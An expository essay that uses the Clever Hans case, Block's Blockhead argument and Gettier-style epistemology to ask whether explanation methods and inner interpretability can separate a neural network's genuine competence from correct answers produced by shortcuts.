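# Whether explainability methods can tell genuine intelligence from coincidental correctness in AI systems

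## Clever Hans and the problem of right answers for wrong reasons

Explanation methods produce a human-readable account of why an AI system gave a particular output. Researchers want them because the systems that are best at recognising images or handling language are too large for anyone to follow step by step, and because a high test score doesn't show how the system achieved it. A system can answer correctly by relying on a coincidental pattern in the test cases that has nothing to do with the problem, and it will keep answering correctly for as long as that pattern holds.

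The standard example of right answers for wrong reasons is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911) traced the horse's answers to small movements that its questioners did not know they were making. Pfungst had to find out by hand what the horse's correct answers depended on, which explanation methods try to do by calculation for AI systems.

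### The horse and the commission

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching the horse Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots. He then showed the horse daily in a Berlin courtyard, free of charge. Hans answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10, for 9/10. He gave the factors of 28, and he spelled words by tapping out the row and place of each letter on the chart. Pfungst reports that experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

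Fraud, the obvious explanation, fitted the evidence badly. Von Osten took no money, and the horse answered other people while he was away. One of them, a zoologist called Schillings, arrived sceptical but within a week was regularly getting right answers from the horse himself.

In September 1904 thirteen men examined the horse over two days. They included Paul Busch, a circus manager who knew the trainers' tricks, and Carl Stumpf, who directed the Psychological Institute at the University of Berlin. They watched different parts of von Osten's body, with one man assigned to the head, another to the eyes and another to a hand, and saw no signals. In a joint statement, they ruled out deliberate signals and, more rashly, unintentional signs of any familiar kind, and called for a serious investigation. They did not claim that the horse could think, but many readers thought they had, and Stumpf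 had to explain afterwards that the group had only meant to settle whether von Osten was cheating.

The commission should have been more worried by five trials in which Schillings gave the horse a number while von Osten was out of the yard. Von Osten then came back and, without knowing the number, asked Hans to do a calculation with it. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. The commission suggested in its record that a misunderstanding about the instructions might explain the errors.

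### Pfungst's tests

Stumpf began the real investigation in October, with Pfungst running the experiments. Pfungst first asked questions to which nobody present knew the answer. He turned number cards so that only the horse could see them. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Pfungst mixed these trials with ordinary ones in which the questioner knew the answer, which made it hard to attribute the failures to tiredness or sulking.

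| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% right of 42 | 8% right of 49 |
| Finding a written word in a row of placards | 100% right of 14 | 0% right of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 right of 31 | 3 right of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 right of 8 | 0 right of 8 |

Pfungst's experimental design was good, but it still let information reach the horse. When he tested Hans's reputed knowledge of the calendar, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right. The groom was standing by and knew which days those four dates fell on. He didn't know the days for more remote dates, and Hans got those wrong.

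Hans was therefore getting the answer from somebody, and Pfungst next had to find out through which sense. He fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of view. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. An earlier test with smaller blinders had been much less clear, because Hans strained to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. Von Osten counted those doubtful trials as ones in which Hans could not see the questioner. By that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing the questioner, and several observers had concluded from tests like this that he needed no visual help.

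Pfungst found the cues by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number von Osten expected, his head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. These movements also explained behavior that spectators had taken for signs of thought. Hans tapped faster for large numbers because questioners leaned further forward for them. If the jerk came a fraction late, Hans stopped his hoof in mid-air and seemed to have caught himself before making a mistake.

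A head movement that accompanies the right answer does not necessarily cause it. The questioner might have been jerking his head because the horse had stopped. Pfungst and his colleagues used stopwatches to try to find out which moved first, with one observer timing the man and another the horse. When Pfungst and Schillings were the questioners, the head nearly always moved first. The readings were poor for von Osten, whose movements were the hardest to see. In all eight of Stumpf's first measurements of him, the horse appeared to move before the man did. The measurements improved with practice, but for von Osten the timing evidence alone would not convince a determined doubter.

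Pfungst settled the matter with an intervention, which means deliberately changing one thing to see whether the result changes as the explanation predicts. Lowering his head a little was enough to start the horse tapping in 29 of 30 trials. He also asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but held still until the count had reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind had the same result.

The horse's mistakes also suggest that he was following people's cues. Hans would fetch a cloth of a named colour from a row on the ground, and he made 63 errors in von Osten's trials. In 73% of them he went to the cloth next to the right one. We would expect this if he followed the direction in which a man was facing, whereas a horse that mixed up colours would confuse similar ones wherever they lay.

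Hans could answer correctly without anyone lying. Pfungst himself got correct answers from the horse before he knew what he was doing to prompt them. Later, in the laboratory, he played the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn concentrated on a number. All but two made the same kind of movement, seldom as large as a millimetre, and none worked out what he was watching for.

Von Osten explained every failure by saying that the horse was stubborn or had lost respect for a questioner who did not know the solution. He had also never tested Hans on material the horse had not been taught. Stumpf regretted not asking for the cube root of 729, which no one had taught Hans. Hans would presumably have tapped 9, and a correct answer to a question he had not been taught to solve should have alarmed von Osten more than any failure. Schillings changed his mind partly because he noticed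 that he could ask the horse impossible questions and still get the answer he had in mind.

### The same fault in machines

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "wolf" and "husky". In machine learning, engineers don't write the sorting rule themselves. They collect training data, which are examples labeled with the right answers, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. The program is often a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before and passes on a result. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large network has so many that an engineer learns almost nothing by reading them.

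To check that the classifier has learned more than its training examples, engineers keep back some of the collection as test data and score the classifier on that. But training data and test data usually come from the same place. If most of the wolves in the collection stand in snow, then snow predicts "wolf" in both sets. This is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and the right answer that has no basis in the task. A classifier that relies on one has found a shortcut, so it scores well on the usual test but fails on a wolf in a summer meadow.

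Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call such models "Clever Hans" predictors. Besides the wolves and snow, they mention a network that associated dumbbells with the arms lifting them and had no separate concept of a dumbbell, and a competition-winning classifier that identified horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs. Von Osten's demonstrations were similarly weak tests because they came from the same source as the horse's training. In nearly all of them, someone who knew the answer stood where the horse could see him, so more demonstrations of the same kind would only have confirmed the horse's score.

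One common type of explanation method scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores are shown as a coloured map over the picture. If the map highlights the snow and not the animal, something is wrong. Samek and Müller point out that in an extreme case a single image can be enough to catch the fault, where conventional evaluation needs a large test set. Such a map roughly corresponds to Pfungst noticing the jerk of the head. Getting the horse to tap 14 for 3 plus 4 was a further test, which a map alone does not provide.

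### Validity, understanding and intelligence

When people ask whether Hans was really clever, or whether a network is, they may be asking any of three things.

Someone who asks whether an AI system's correct answers show genuine intelligence may be asking one of three questions. The first is whether the system's strategy is valid for its task. A strategy is the regular way a system gets from input to answer, whether or not a person would do it that way, and it is valid if it works across the cases the task covers, including cases where no coincidental cue gives away the answer. The second is whether the system understands the task, in the sense of having some grasp of what numbers or wolves are. Von Osten very much wanted Hans to have this kind of understanding. He spent long sessions lifting a cloth off wooden pins to teach Hans the meaning of "and", because he believed no one could understand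 a number without it. The third is whether the system is intelligent, which concerns the system as a whole more than any one task. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligence depends on the inner process at all, and they often discuss the test case of Blockhead, an imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored replies.

Having a good strategy for a task is different from being intelligent. A pocket calculator has an excellent strategy for addition, but hardly anyone thinks it understands sums, let alone that it is intelligent. Hans's strategy was useless for arithmetic, yet Pfungst credited him with intense, sustained attention and a power of perceiving movement well beyond the average person's. Hans had also worked out how to use the cues without anyone meaning to teach him. Some people would call that intelligent and others would not, but his inability to do arithmetic does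 not settle the question.

The two investigators drew different conclusions. In his report of December 1904, Stumpf argued that if four years of such patient teaching had brought out no trace of conceptual thought, this supported the old philosophical view that animals lack it, at least for animals up to the level of the horse. Pfungst was more cautious. He thought a stabled, harnessed, isolated horse might be a poor example of what horses can do, and that no one had yet proposed a suitable method for detecting conceptual thought in animals. His caution seems right, because the experiments established how Hans got his answers but not what a horse is capable of.

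### Exposing a false success and certifying a real one

Pfungst was less careful about what a pass would have meant. He wrote in his plan that if Hans answered correctly when the questioner did not know the answer, only a rational process could explain it, so the examination would be over and von Osten vindicated. This conflates validity with thinking, and a pass would not have established even validity. The groom could still have been supplying the cue, as he did with the calendar. Critics at the time had also suggested that the horse had memorised many answers, and a pass on familiar questions would not have ruled that out. The commission had made much the same mistake when it assumed that signs its members failed to see were absent.

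Showing that a success is spurious is easier than showing that it is genuine. An investigator only has to find one thing that the answers depend on and should not, remove it, and see the score drop, as Hans's did from 98% to 8%. Showing that a success is genuine requires ruling out every other way the same answers could have been produced. Nobody has a complete list of those, least of all for a network whose input is hundreds of thousands of pixels.

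Samek and Müller recommend explanations both for unmasking Clever Hans predictors and for verifying that a system is not one and solves its problem robustly. The case for unmasking is much stronger. A map that highlights the snow is a good reason to distrust the wolf classifier. If the map highlights the animal instead, the snow probably didn't cause that answer, but the network might still be relying on the shape of the muzzle or on a collar that only the huskies wear.

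## Whether the inner process matters to intelligence

Pfungst traced where Hans's answers came from and found that the horse could not do arithmetic. Some philosophers think that intelligence always depends partly on how a system produces its answers. Others think that if a system would respond sensibly to anything we could put to it, the question of whether it is intelligent is settled. On the first view, evidence about the inside of a neural network can bear directly on whether the network is intelligent, while on the second it can only help us predict what the network will do.

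### Turing's test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In a 1952 discussion, Turing said that asking whether a machine could pass was not quite the same as asking whether it could think, but that it seemed near enough. So he treated passing as sufficient for thinking, but not as necessary, because he accepted that a machine might think in a way too unlike ours to pass.

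*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, by the philosopher Ned Block (1981), gives the best-known argument that passing the Turing test isn't sufficient for intelligence either. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than having more of it than others. He argues against behaviourism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent is a matter of how a system behaves or would behave. He first repairs Turing's idea so that his argument doesn't depend on flaws a behaviourist could easily fix.

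One flaw of the Turing test is that the result depends on the judge. A strict judge might fail an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, and a gullible judge might pass a stupid one. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning people's sentences back on them. If a user typed that her father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

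Block therefore drops the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that we can define a sensible reply without mentioning intelligence. He also requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, since an intelligent being might be paralysed or playing dumb. The repaired view is that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

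Block defends the opposing view, psychologism, according to which whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the inner process that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to every possible input even though only one of them is intelligent.

Behaviourists had long faced the objection that a perfect actor could show all the signs of pain without being in pain. The objection doesn't carry over easily to intelligence, because it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, but Block's machine is supposed to be an example.

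### Block's machine

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine that looks up every reply in a stored table could respond sensibly to anything a person typed, in a test of any fixed length.
2. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
3. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and the way a system produces its responses matters too.

For the first premise, Block points out that a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the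 judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead.

A critic might object that a proper test should have no time limit. Block replies that people couldn't pass an unlimited test either, because they eventually die.

The second premise rests on our reaction to learning how the machine works. Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability.

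Block doesn't think borrowing is the only problem, though. He says the machine would be just as stupid if the same table had arisen by cosmic accident, with no programmers, because what it does with the table is so simple. He thinks intelligence needs some "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he can't say much more than that.

Block's psychologism is a modest doctrine. He holds that at least one kind of process rules out intelligence, but not that intelligence requires our kind of process. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology is organised quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

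### An impossible machine

Blockhead's table is finite, but no one could build it. Take conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000 choices for each word, so the number of possible forms is

10,000^100 = (10^4)^100 = 10^400.

The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. If each entry took one atom, storing every 20-word conversation would use them all. Most of these word sequences are gibberish, but the machine would still be far too large without them. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour of conversation, which gives 10^1500 conversations.

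The computer scientist Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that philosophers should take numbers like these seriously. Computational complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem, such as time or memory, grow with the problem's size n. Computer scientists roughly count a method as efficient if these resources grow like n² or some other polynomial, and as inefficient if they grow exponentially, like 2^n. The lookup table grows exponentially, since every extra word multiplies its size by 10,000.

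Aaronson writes that critics have replied to arguments of this kind by saying that we can learn little about machines that could exist from a table too big for the universe. If a compact, efficient program could carry on any conversation, we would have to explain how such a small program did it. The obvious explanation is that it contains representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, which we expect to find in a mind.

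Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, because it would make the difference between a mind and a mindless table depend on how a program's use of resources grows. He is arguing against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that computers can't do what human mathematicians do. For this he needs only the weaker point that some program could in principle reproduce any conversation of bounded length. Anyone who says computers can't pass Turing's test must therefore claim that passing would take too much time, memory or code.

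Block had already considered the objection that his example would be too large to build. He answered that behaviourists were trying to explain what intelligence is. If intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, then nothing unintelligent could have that capacity in any universe. A single coherent example therefore refutes the account, even if the laws of physics prevent anyone from building it.

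The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that behaviourists could amend the account so that a system counts as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on the inner process. He also objects that if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans may not qualify, since our own methods may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. But if postponing it is enough, an efficient enough version of his machine might qualify.

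Block seems right that the size of the lookup table doesn't make the behaviourist definition of intelligence correct. But we know that a real machine isn't Blockhead, so the argument from efficiency makes good performance on a very wide range of questions better evidence of a rich inner process than Block's example might suggest.

The argument from efficiency rules out a complete table of replies, because memory is limited, but it doesn't rule out a simple trick that works on the questions people happen to ask. Clever Hans had an ordinary horse's brain and used such a trick, which worked because the questioner had already done the sum. Block himself suggested that a small number of stored conversations plus ELIZA's tricks might do as well in a test as most people, who get bored and misread things.

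### Replies from the behaviourist side

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that Block's lookup-table machine isn't intelligent but denies that its inner process is the reason. He thinks the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour. He compares the machine to a suitor reciting love poetry that someone else whispers to him, because it says only what others have told it to say. The comparison fits the machine as Block first describes it, but it fits less well if the table came about by accident, since then nobody supplied the words. It is also unclear whether a behaviourist can use the comparison, because it depends on where the words came from, which is a fact about the causes of the behaviour.

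A bolder reply is that Blockhead would be intelligent if it existed. The philosopher Michael Dummett held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge of the language as a person, however different its mechanism. Interpretationists similarly hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes best sense when someone attributes them to you. Blockhead could discuss anything for an hour as well as Aunt Bertha could, so it is hard to see what it lacks on these views.

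People who take this view have to explain why the machine seems so stupid. They could say that we picture something like a card index, when the real table would be larger than anything we can imagine. Block concedes that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. William Lycan had objected to another of Block's examples by asking readers to imagine being shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's sensory cortex. They would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that this had anything to do with experience. Block replies that he has traced the intuition about the table to the extreme simplicity of its processing. That makes the second premise plausible, but there is little else to persuade someone who doesn't share the intuition.

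A third group accepts that inner capacities matter and uses behaviour to find out about them. In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard (2024) proposes that researchers identify mental capacities sufficient for human communication, such as recognising what a speaker intends, then choose experiments that test for those capacities and adapt them for AI. If an AI system gets human-like results, that is evidence that it has the capacities. Bonard notes that we do not need to understand how people's brains work to know that they communicate, and he sees no need to demand more of machines.

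### Grzankowski's case for looking inside

In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Alex Grzankowski thinks we need more than good answers to judge whether a system is intelligent. He is responding to Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who in 2023 gave GPT-4, a language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text), a long series of tasks inspired by research on human intelligence. They concluded from its answers that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

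Grzankowski's first worry is that a psychological test that is good enough for children may not be good enough for GPT-4. When a crow bends a piece of straw to fish food out of a bottle, we take this as a sign of intelligence partly because of what we already know about crows. Evolutionary biology and neuroscience suggest that something similar to human problem solving is going on. The same goes for a child who passes a false belief test, which checks whether she understands that other people can be mistaken. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, which has no brain and was trained on a vast amount of internet text. This is also a reasonable answer to Bonard's comparison with people, since each of us has plenty of evidence that other people work roughly as we do.

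The second worry is mimicry, which Grzankowski divides into two kinds. Blockhead is an inflexible mimic, since it only follows its table. GPT-4 isn't obviously inflexible, but he thinks a flexible system can be a mimic too. He illustrates this with a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers them itself. The octopus may answer well, but it doesn't know that the word "coconut" has anything to do with coconuts.

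On Grzankowski's view, the octopus lacks any sensitivity to what the signals mean. He takes his account of meaning from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a state inside an animal reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. At first this is only a correlation. If the animal then learns to reach up whenever the state occurs, because doing so gets it fruit, the state acquires a function. It now represents fruit, and it leads to reaching because of what it represents.

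A thermostat has something similar in its metal strip, which bends with the temperature and switches the boiler on. But an engineer gave the strip that job, and nobody would call the thermostat intelligent. Grzankowski is interested in systems that acquire their representations by learning, as the animal did. A neural network might also acquire them this way, because training adjusts its weights according to what works.

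This gives Grzankowski something to look for inside a network, and he discusses one process he considers unintelligent and one that may be intelligent. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, researchers found a circuit that, when a text has already mentioned John and Mary, completes "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary" by discarding whichever name has occurred twice. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process. He is more impressed by Othello-GPT, a network that learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. When researchers altered what seemed to be its internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to match. He says that if the network does keep such a record, it shows a real spark of intelligence.

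Bonard objects to judging AI by its algorithms because modern networks are too complicated for anyone to analyse in that way. GPT-2 Small has about 117 million adjustable numbers, and GPT-4 is vastly larger. Grzankowski accepts that his examples are only a proof of concept. If researchers could never analyse large systems in the same way, we could not use his standard to judge the systems people most want to know about.

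Bonard also warns against drawing conclusions from how a system starts out. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that language models can't have the knowledge needed for real communication because their design includes no knowledge of the world. Bonard points out that the models might acquire this knowledge in training. Grzankowski avoids this mistake by looking at what a network contains after training.

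The verdict that a process is dumb is harder to defend. Grzankowski suggests that a competent speaker would choose "Mary" because John is doing the giving and people don't usually give things to themselves. Perhaps, but someone reading quickly might just pick the name that is left over, and we wouldn't conclude that she didn't know English. Lycan's point applies here, because almost any process looks mechanical if we describe it in small enough steps. Grzankowski partly answers this by saying that researchers should look for representations and not only the lowest-level mechanism. He doesn't claim to have a full account of which processes count as intelligent, and without one, a single dumb process is better evidence about one task than about the whole system.

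### Whether language models are lookup tables

Language models can't literally be the lookup tables with an element of chance that sceptics sometimes describe, except for the shortest inputs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, too few to store a separate reply to every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^16 sequences of four words, or nearly 60,000 for each of those numbers.

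A large language model could be storing many common phrases and patterns and stitching them together. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether such memorising and retrieval could explain everything these models do. Yetman treats this as a question about algorithms, following the neuroscientist David Marr and the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner. To answer it, researchers have to identify the information-bearing structures in a model and the rules by which the model moves from one to the next.

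Yetman concludes that retrieval fails to explain some important cases, and that the only workable explanation in those cases is that the model uses representations. This conclusion is compatible with retrieval explaining much of what the models do, and it leaves open whether they understand anything. Buckner is optimistic about what deep learning can teach us about human cognition, but thinks that speculation about the intelligence of language models themselves is misplaced.

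The argument depends on what counts as a representation. Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state R of a system to represent some feature z:

- R carries information about z. In the mathematical sense, this means that learning the state of R reduces uncertainty about z. If H(z) is the uncertainty about z beforehand and H(z|R) is what remains once R is known, the difference H(z) − H(z|R) must be greater than zero.
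- The system can use that information. Someone who can use a map of Toronto only to mop up spilled milk can't use what it tells them about the streets.
- Using the information enables the system to behave in a way that is related to z and that holds up when circumstances change a little.
- R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

These conditions are useful because they rule out many correlations that aren't used for anything. For example, a map carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate.

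Yetman's and Dretske's accounts of representation do not separate good strategies from shortcuts. A wolf classifier that relies on snow may well have an internal state that carries information about snow and robustly controls its answers. By Yetman's conditions, that state would represent snow. Hans presumably had a learned representation of the questioner's head movements, as Dretske's account requires. So finding a representation shows that a system is doing more than retrieving stored answers, but to find out whether it is solving the problem we set, we also need to know what the representation is about.

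### Answers per bit stored

A recent proposal tries to turn the contrast with lookup tables into a definition of intelligence. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the "intelligence density" of a system as

log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length in bits of its full description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in describing the other more briefly.

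For the table of 100-word conversations, N is 10^400, so log₂ N is about 1,300. Each stored reply also takes about 1,300 bits, which makes C about 10^403 bits. The density is therefore about 10^−400, or effectively zero.

A short program that multiplies numbers of any length does much better. As the numbers get longer, its possible outputs increase without limit, while the program stays the same size. Choi says a system "knows" a domain if its density grows without limit in this way, and that it merely memorises if its description has to grow with the number of its answers.

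This idea captures an important part of the difference between learning a method and learning a list. It also puts Choi on Block's side of the argument, since the length of a system's description depends on what is inside the system. But the idea has serious problems as a definition of intelligence.

A system's density depends on the domain we choose and how finely we describe the system. Choi accepts this and says that intelligence is always relative to a domain, but this means a brain or a language model has no single score. The test for independent outputs uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, which no procedure can calculate in general. Choi treats it as an ideal that real judges approximate.

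Choi's standard also gives some strange results. By that standard, an electronic circuit that correctly adds any two numbers of a fixed length doesn't know addition, because adding longer numbers would take a larger circuit. Yet a one-line program that repeats whatever a user types seems to do extremely well, because it is tiny and its possible outputs have no limit.

The measure isn't much help with shortcuts either. The rule "if there is snow, answer wolf" is very short and applies to an unlimited number of photographs. Choi's requirement that outputs be correct across the whole domain would exclude the rule, but someone would first have to notice that the test has no wolves in summer meadows, which can't be detected from the density.

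### Which facts about process matter

If psychologism is right, two systems that behave identically can differ in intelligence because their inner processes differ. The discussion so far suggests that it matters whether a system retrieves its answers or works them out, and whether it has internal states that stand for the things the task is about. On Grzankowski's view, it also matters whether those states guide the output because of what they stand for, and whether the system acquired them by learning. Block's argument gives a clear example of a system with too little of this, but nobody has shown how much is enough.

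If psychologism is wrong, none of these facts can make an otherwise perfect performer unintelligent. But behaviourists still have a reason to care about process. Their definition covers a system's responses to every remark anyone might make, while a tester can try only a few, and the inner process is evidence about the rest. Once Pfungst knew that Hans was watching the questioner's head, he could predict the horse's mistakes, and someone who knows that a classifier relies on snow can predict the classifier's mistakes too. A behaviourist needs this information as much as Block does, because a system that relies on a shortcut lacks the capacity its test score suggests.

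Grzankowski describes a case where the two concerns overlap. Two models decide on mortgage applications, and neither has approved any Hispanic American applicant. One responds to a bizarre, financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with being Hispanic. The other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it to decide. Grzankowski thinks that the bank should shut down both models, but that the second is morally worse because it implements racism.

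He rightly presents this as a reason to look inside. But the two models differ in their behavioural dispositions, even if they have made the same decisions so far, because they would treat a Hispanic applicant without the bizarre property differently. A behaviourist could therefore recognise the difference too, and could test for it by inventing such an applicant. The tester would first have to know or guess the bizarre property, though, which is hard to do from the decisions alone.

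## When a correct answer counts as a coincidence

When the wolf classifier that relies on snow answers correctly, it seems natural to say that it was right by coincidence, even though it applies the same rule every time and so isn't lucky in the way that a correct guess is. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in people since the 1960s: a person can have good reasons for a true belief and still be right only by luck. We can apply their tests to machines without assuming that machines have beliefs.

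### True beliefs that are not knowledge

Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives two counterexamples. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

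In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city he picked at random. Jones's car turns out to be rented, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

In both cases, Smith reasons from a falsehood and reaches a conclusion that is true by coincidence. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes a man, Henry, who makes no such mistake. Henry is driving through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. Normally we would say he knows it is a barn. But suppose the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and Henry happens to be looking at a real one. Most of us would then hesitate to say that he knows, although his eyesight and evidence are just as good as before. Goldman argues that we know something only if we can tell it apart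 from the relevant alternatives, and in this district a fake barn is a relevant alternative.

Later philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard, developed a similar idea called safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. More exactly, it must be true in nearly all the situations that could easily have arisen and in which the person formed it in the same way. Henry's belief is unsafe because he could easily have been looking at a facade.

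Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, judges beliefs as he judges an archer's shots. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. Suppose a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt. Sosa thinks that knowledge is apt belief, and Pritchard finds it compelling that success has a special value when it comes from ability.

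Aptness doesn't require safety. Sosa imagines a hunter who shoots on a stormy day after drinking. If he is just sober enough and the wind happens to drop, his shot can be apt even though it could easily have missed. By the same reasoning, Henry's belief might be apt, since he used his good eyesight to identify a real barn.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle asked how we tell skill from luck. We find out whether a soldier who hit the bull's eye was lucky by watching what he does when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. We put a drunkard's brilliant chess move down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules. For Ryle, we are trying to learn what the person could and would do in other circumstances, not looking for a hidden mental event behind the shot or the move. We can ask the same question about a machine whether or not psychologism is true.

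Ryle required more than success to call a performance intelligent. A clock keeps good time and a trained seal does its tricks perfectly, but neither is intelligent. An intelligent performer notices mistakes and learns from them, while someone acting from habit repeats what he did before. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, objects that Ryle conflates two senses of acting automatically. We may call an action automatic to explain how someone did it well without paying attention, or to explain why it went wrong. So a classifier whose weights stay fixed after training may act automatically and still have a valid strategy.

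### A detector that looks for grass

Suppose an engineer trains a cow detector on photographs from a dairy farm, and the detector learns to answer "cow" whenever a photograph shows grass. The engineer tests it on 1,000 more photographs from the same farm:

| | Grass in the photograph | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 480 | 20 |
| No cow | 25 | 475 |

The detector gets 955 of the 1,000 cases right (480 + 475), or 95.5%. When it answers "cow", it is right 480 times out of 505, or about 95%.

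Now suppose the engineer tries it on 100 photographs of a sandy beach, half of which have a cow in them. The detector answers "no cow" every time. It is right about half the photographs, which is no better than tossing a coin, and it misses all 50 cows. If a fraction q of the photographs come from the beach and the rest from the farm, its accuracy is

0.955(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.955 − 0.455q.

This figure is 95.5% with no beach photographs, about 91% when one in ten photographs shows a beach, and about 73% when half do. The detector uses the same rule in all three cases.

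Gettier's cases show that a right answer and a good record aren't enough for knowledge, but they don't settle whether the detector is right by coincidence in the 480 photographs where it correctly finds a cow on grass. The closest parallel to Smith's case would be a photograph of a cow standing on a green tarpaulin that the detector mistakes for grass. Most of the 480 photographs involve no such mistake, because both the cow and the grass are real.

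Goldman's test is more useful. If the cow had walked out of the frame, the detector would still have answered "cow". That matters only if an empty field is a relevant alternative. If a farm worker takes photographs only when a cow is there, empty fields will be rare. But if a fixed camera photographs the field all day, and cows are there only 20% of the time, the answer "cow" will be wrong 80% of the time. The detector's correct answers would then be unsafe, since any of them could easily have been wrong. Similarly, the detector correctly answers "no cow" for an empty beach, but it would have given the same answer if a cow had been standing there.

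Sosa's test doesn't require a mind, since he says that thermostats and bridges can also perform well or badly. The detector may be very good at finding grass, but grass leads it to the right answer only because of where this farm's cows stand and when people photograph them. This resembles the second gust of wind that blows the archer's arrow back on course, so the detector's answers don't seem apt. A defender of the detector could reply that archers also need suitable conditions, such as good light and little wind, and that grass is one of the detector's conditions. To answer this, we have to decide which conditions a cow detector should be able to handle.

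The same problem comes up if we follow Ryle and test for skill by moving the target. A cow detector that fails on beaches seems unskilled, but we don't call an archer unskilled because he misses in a hurricane.

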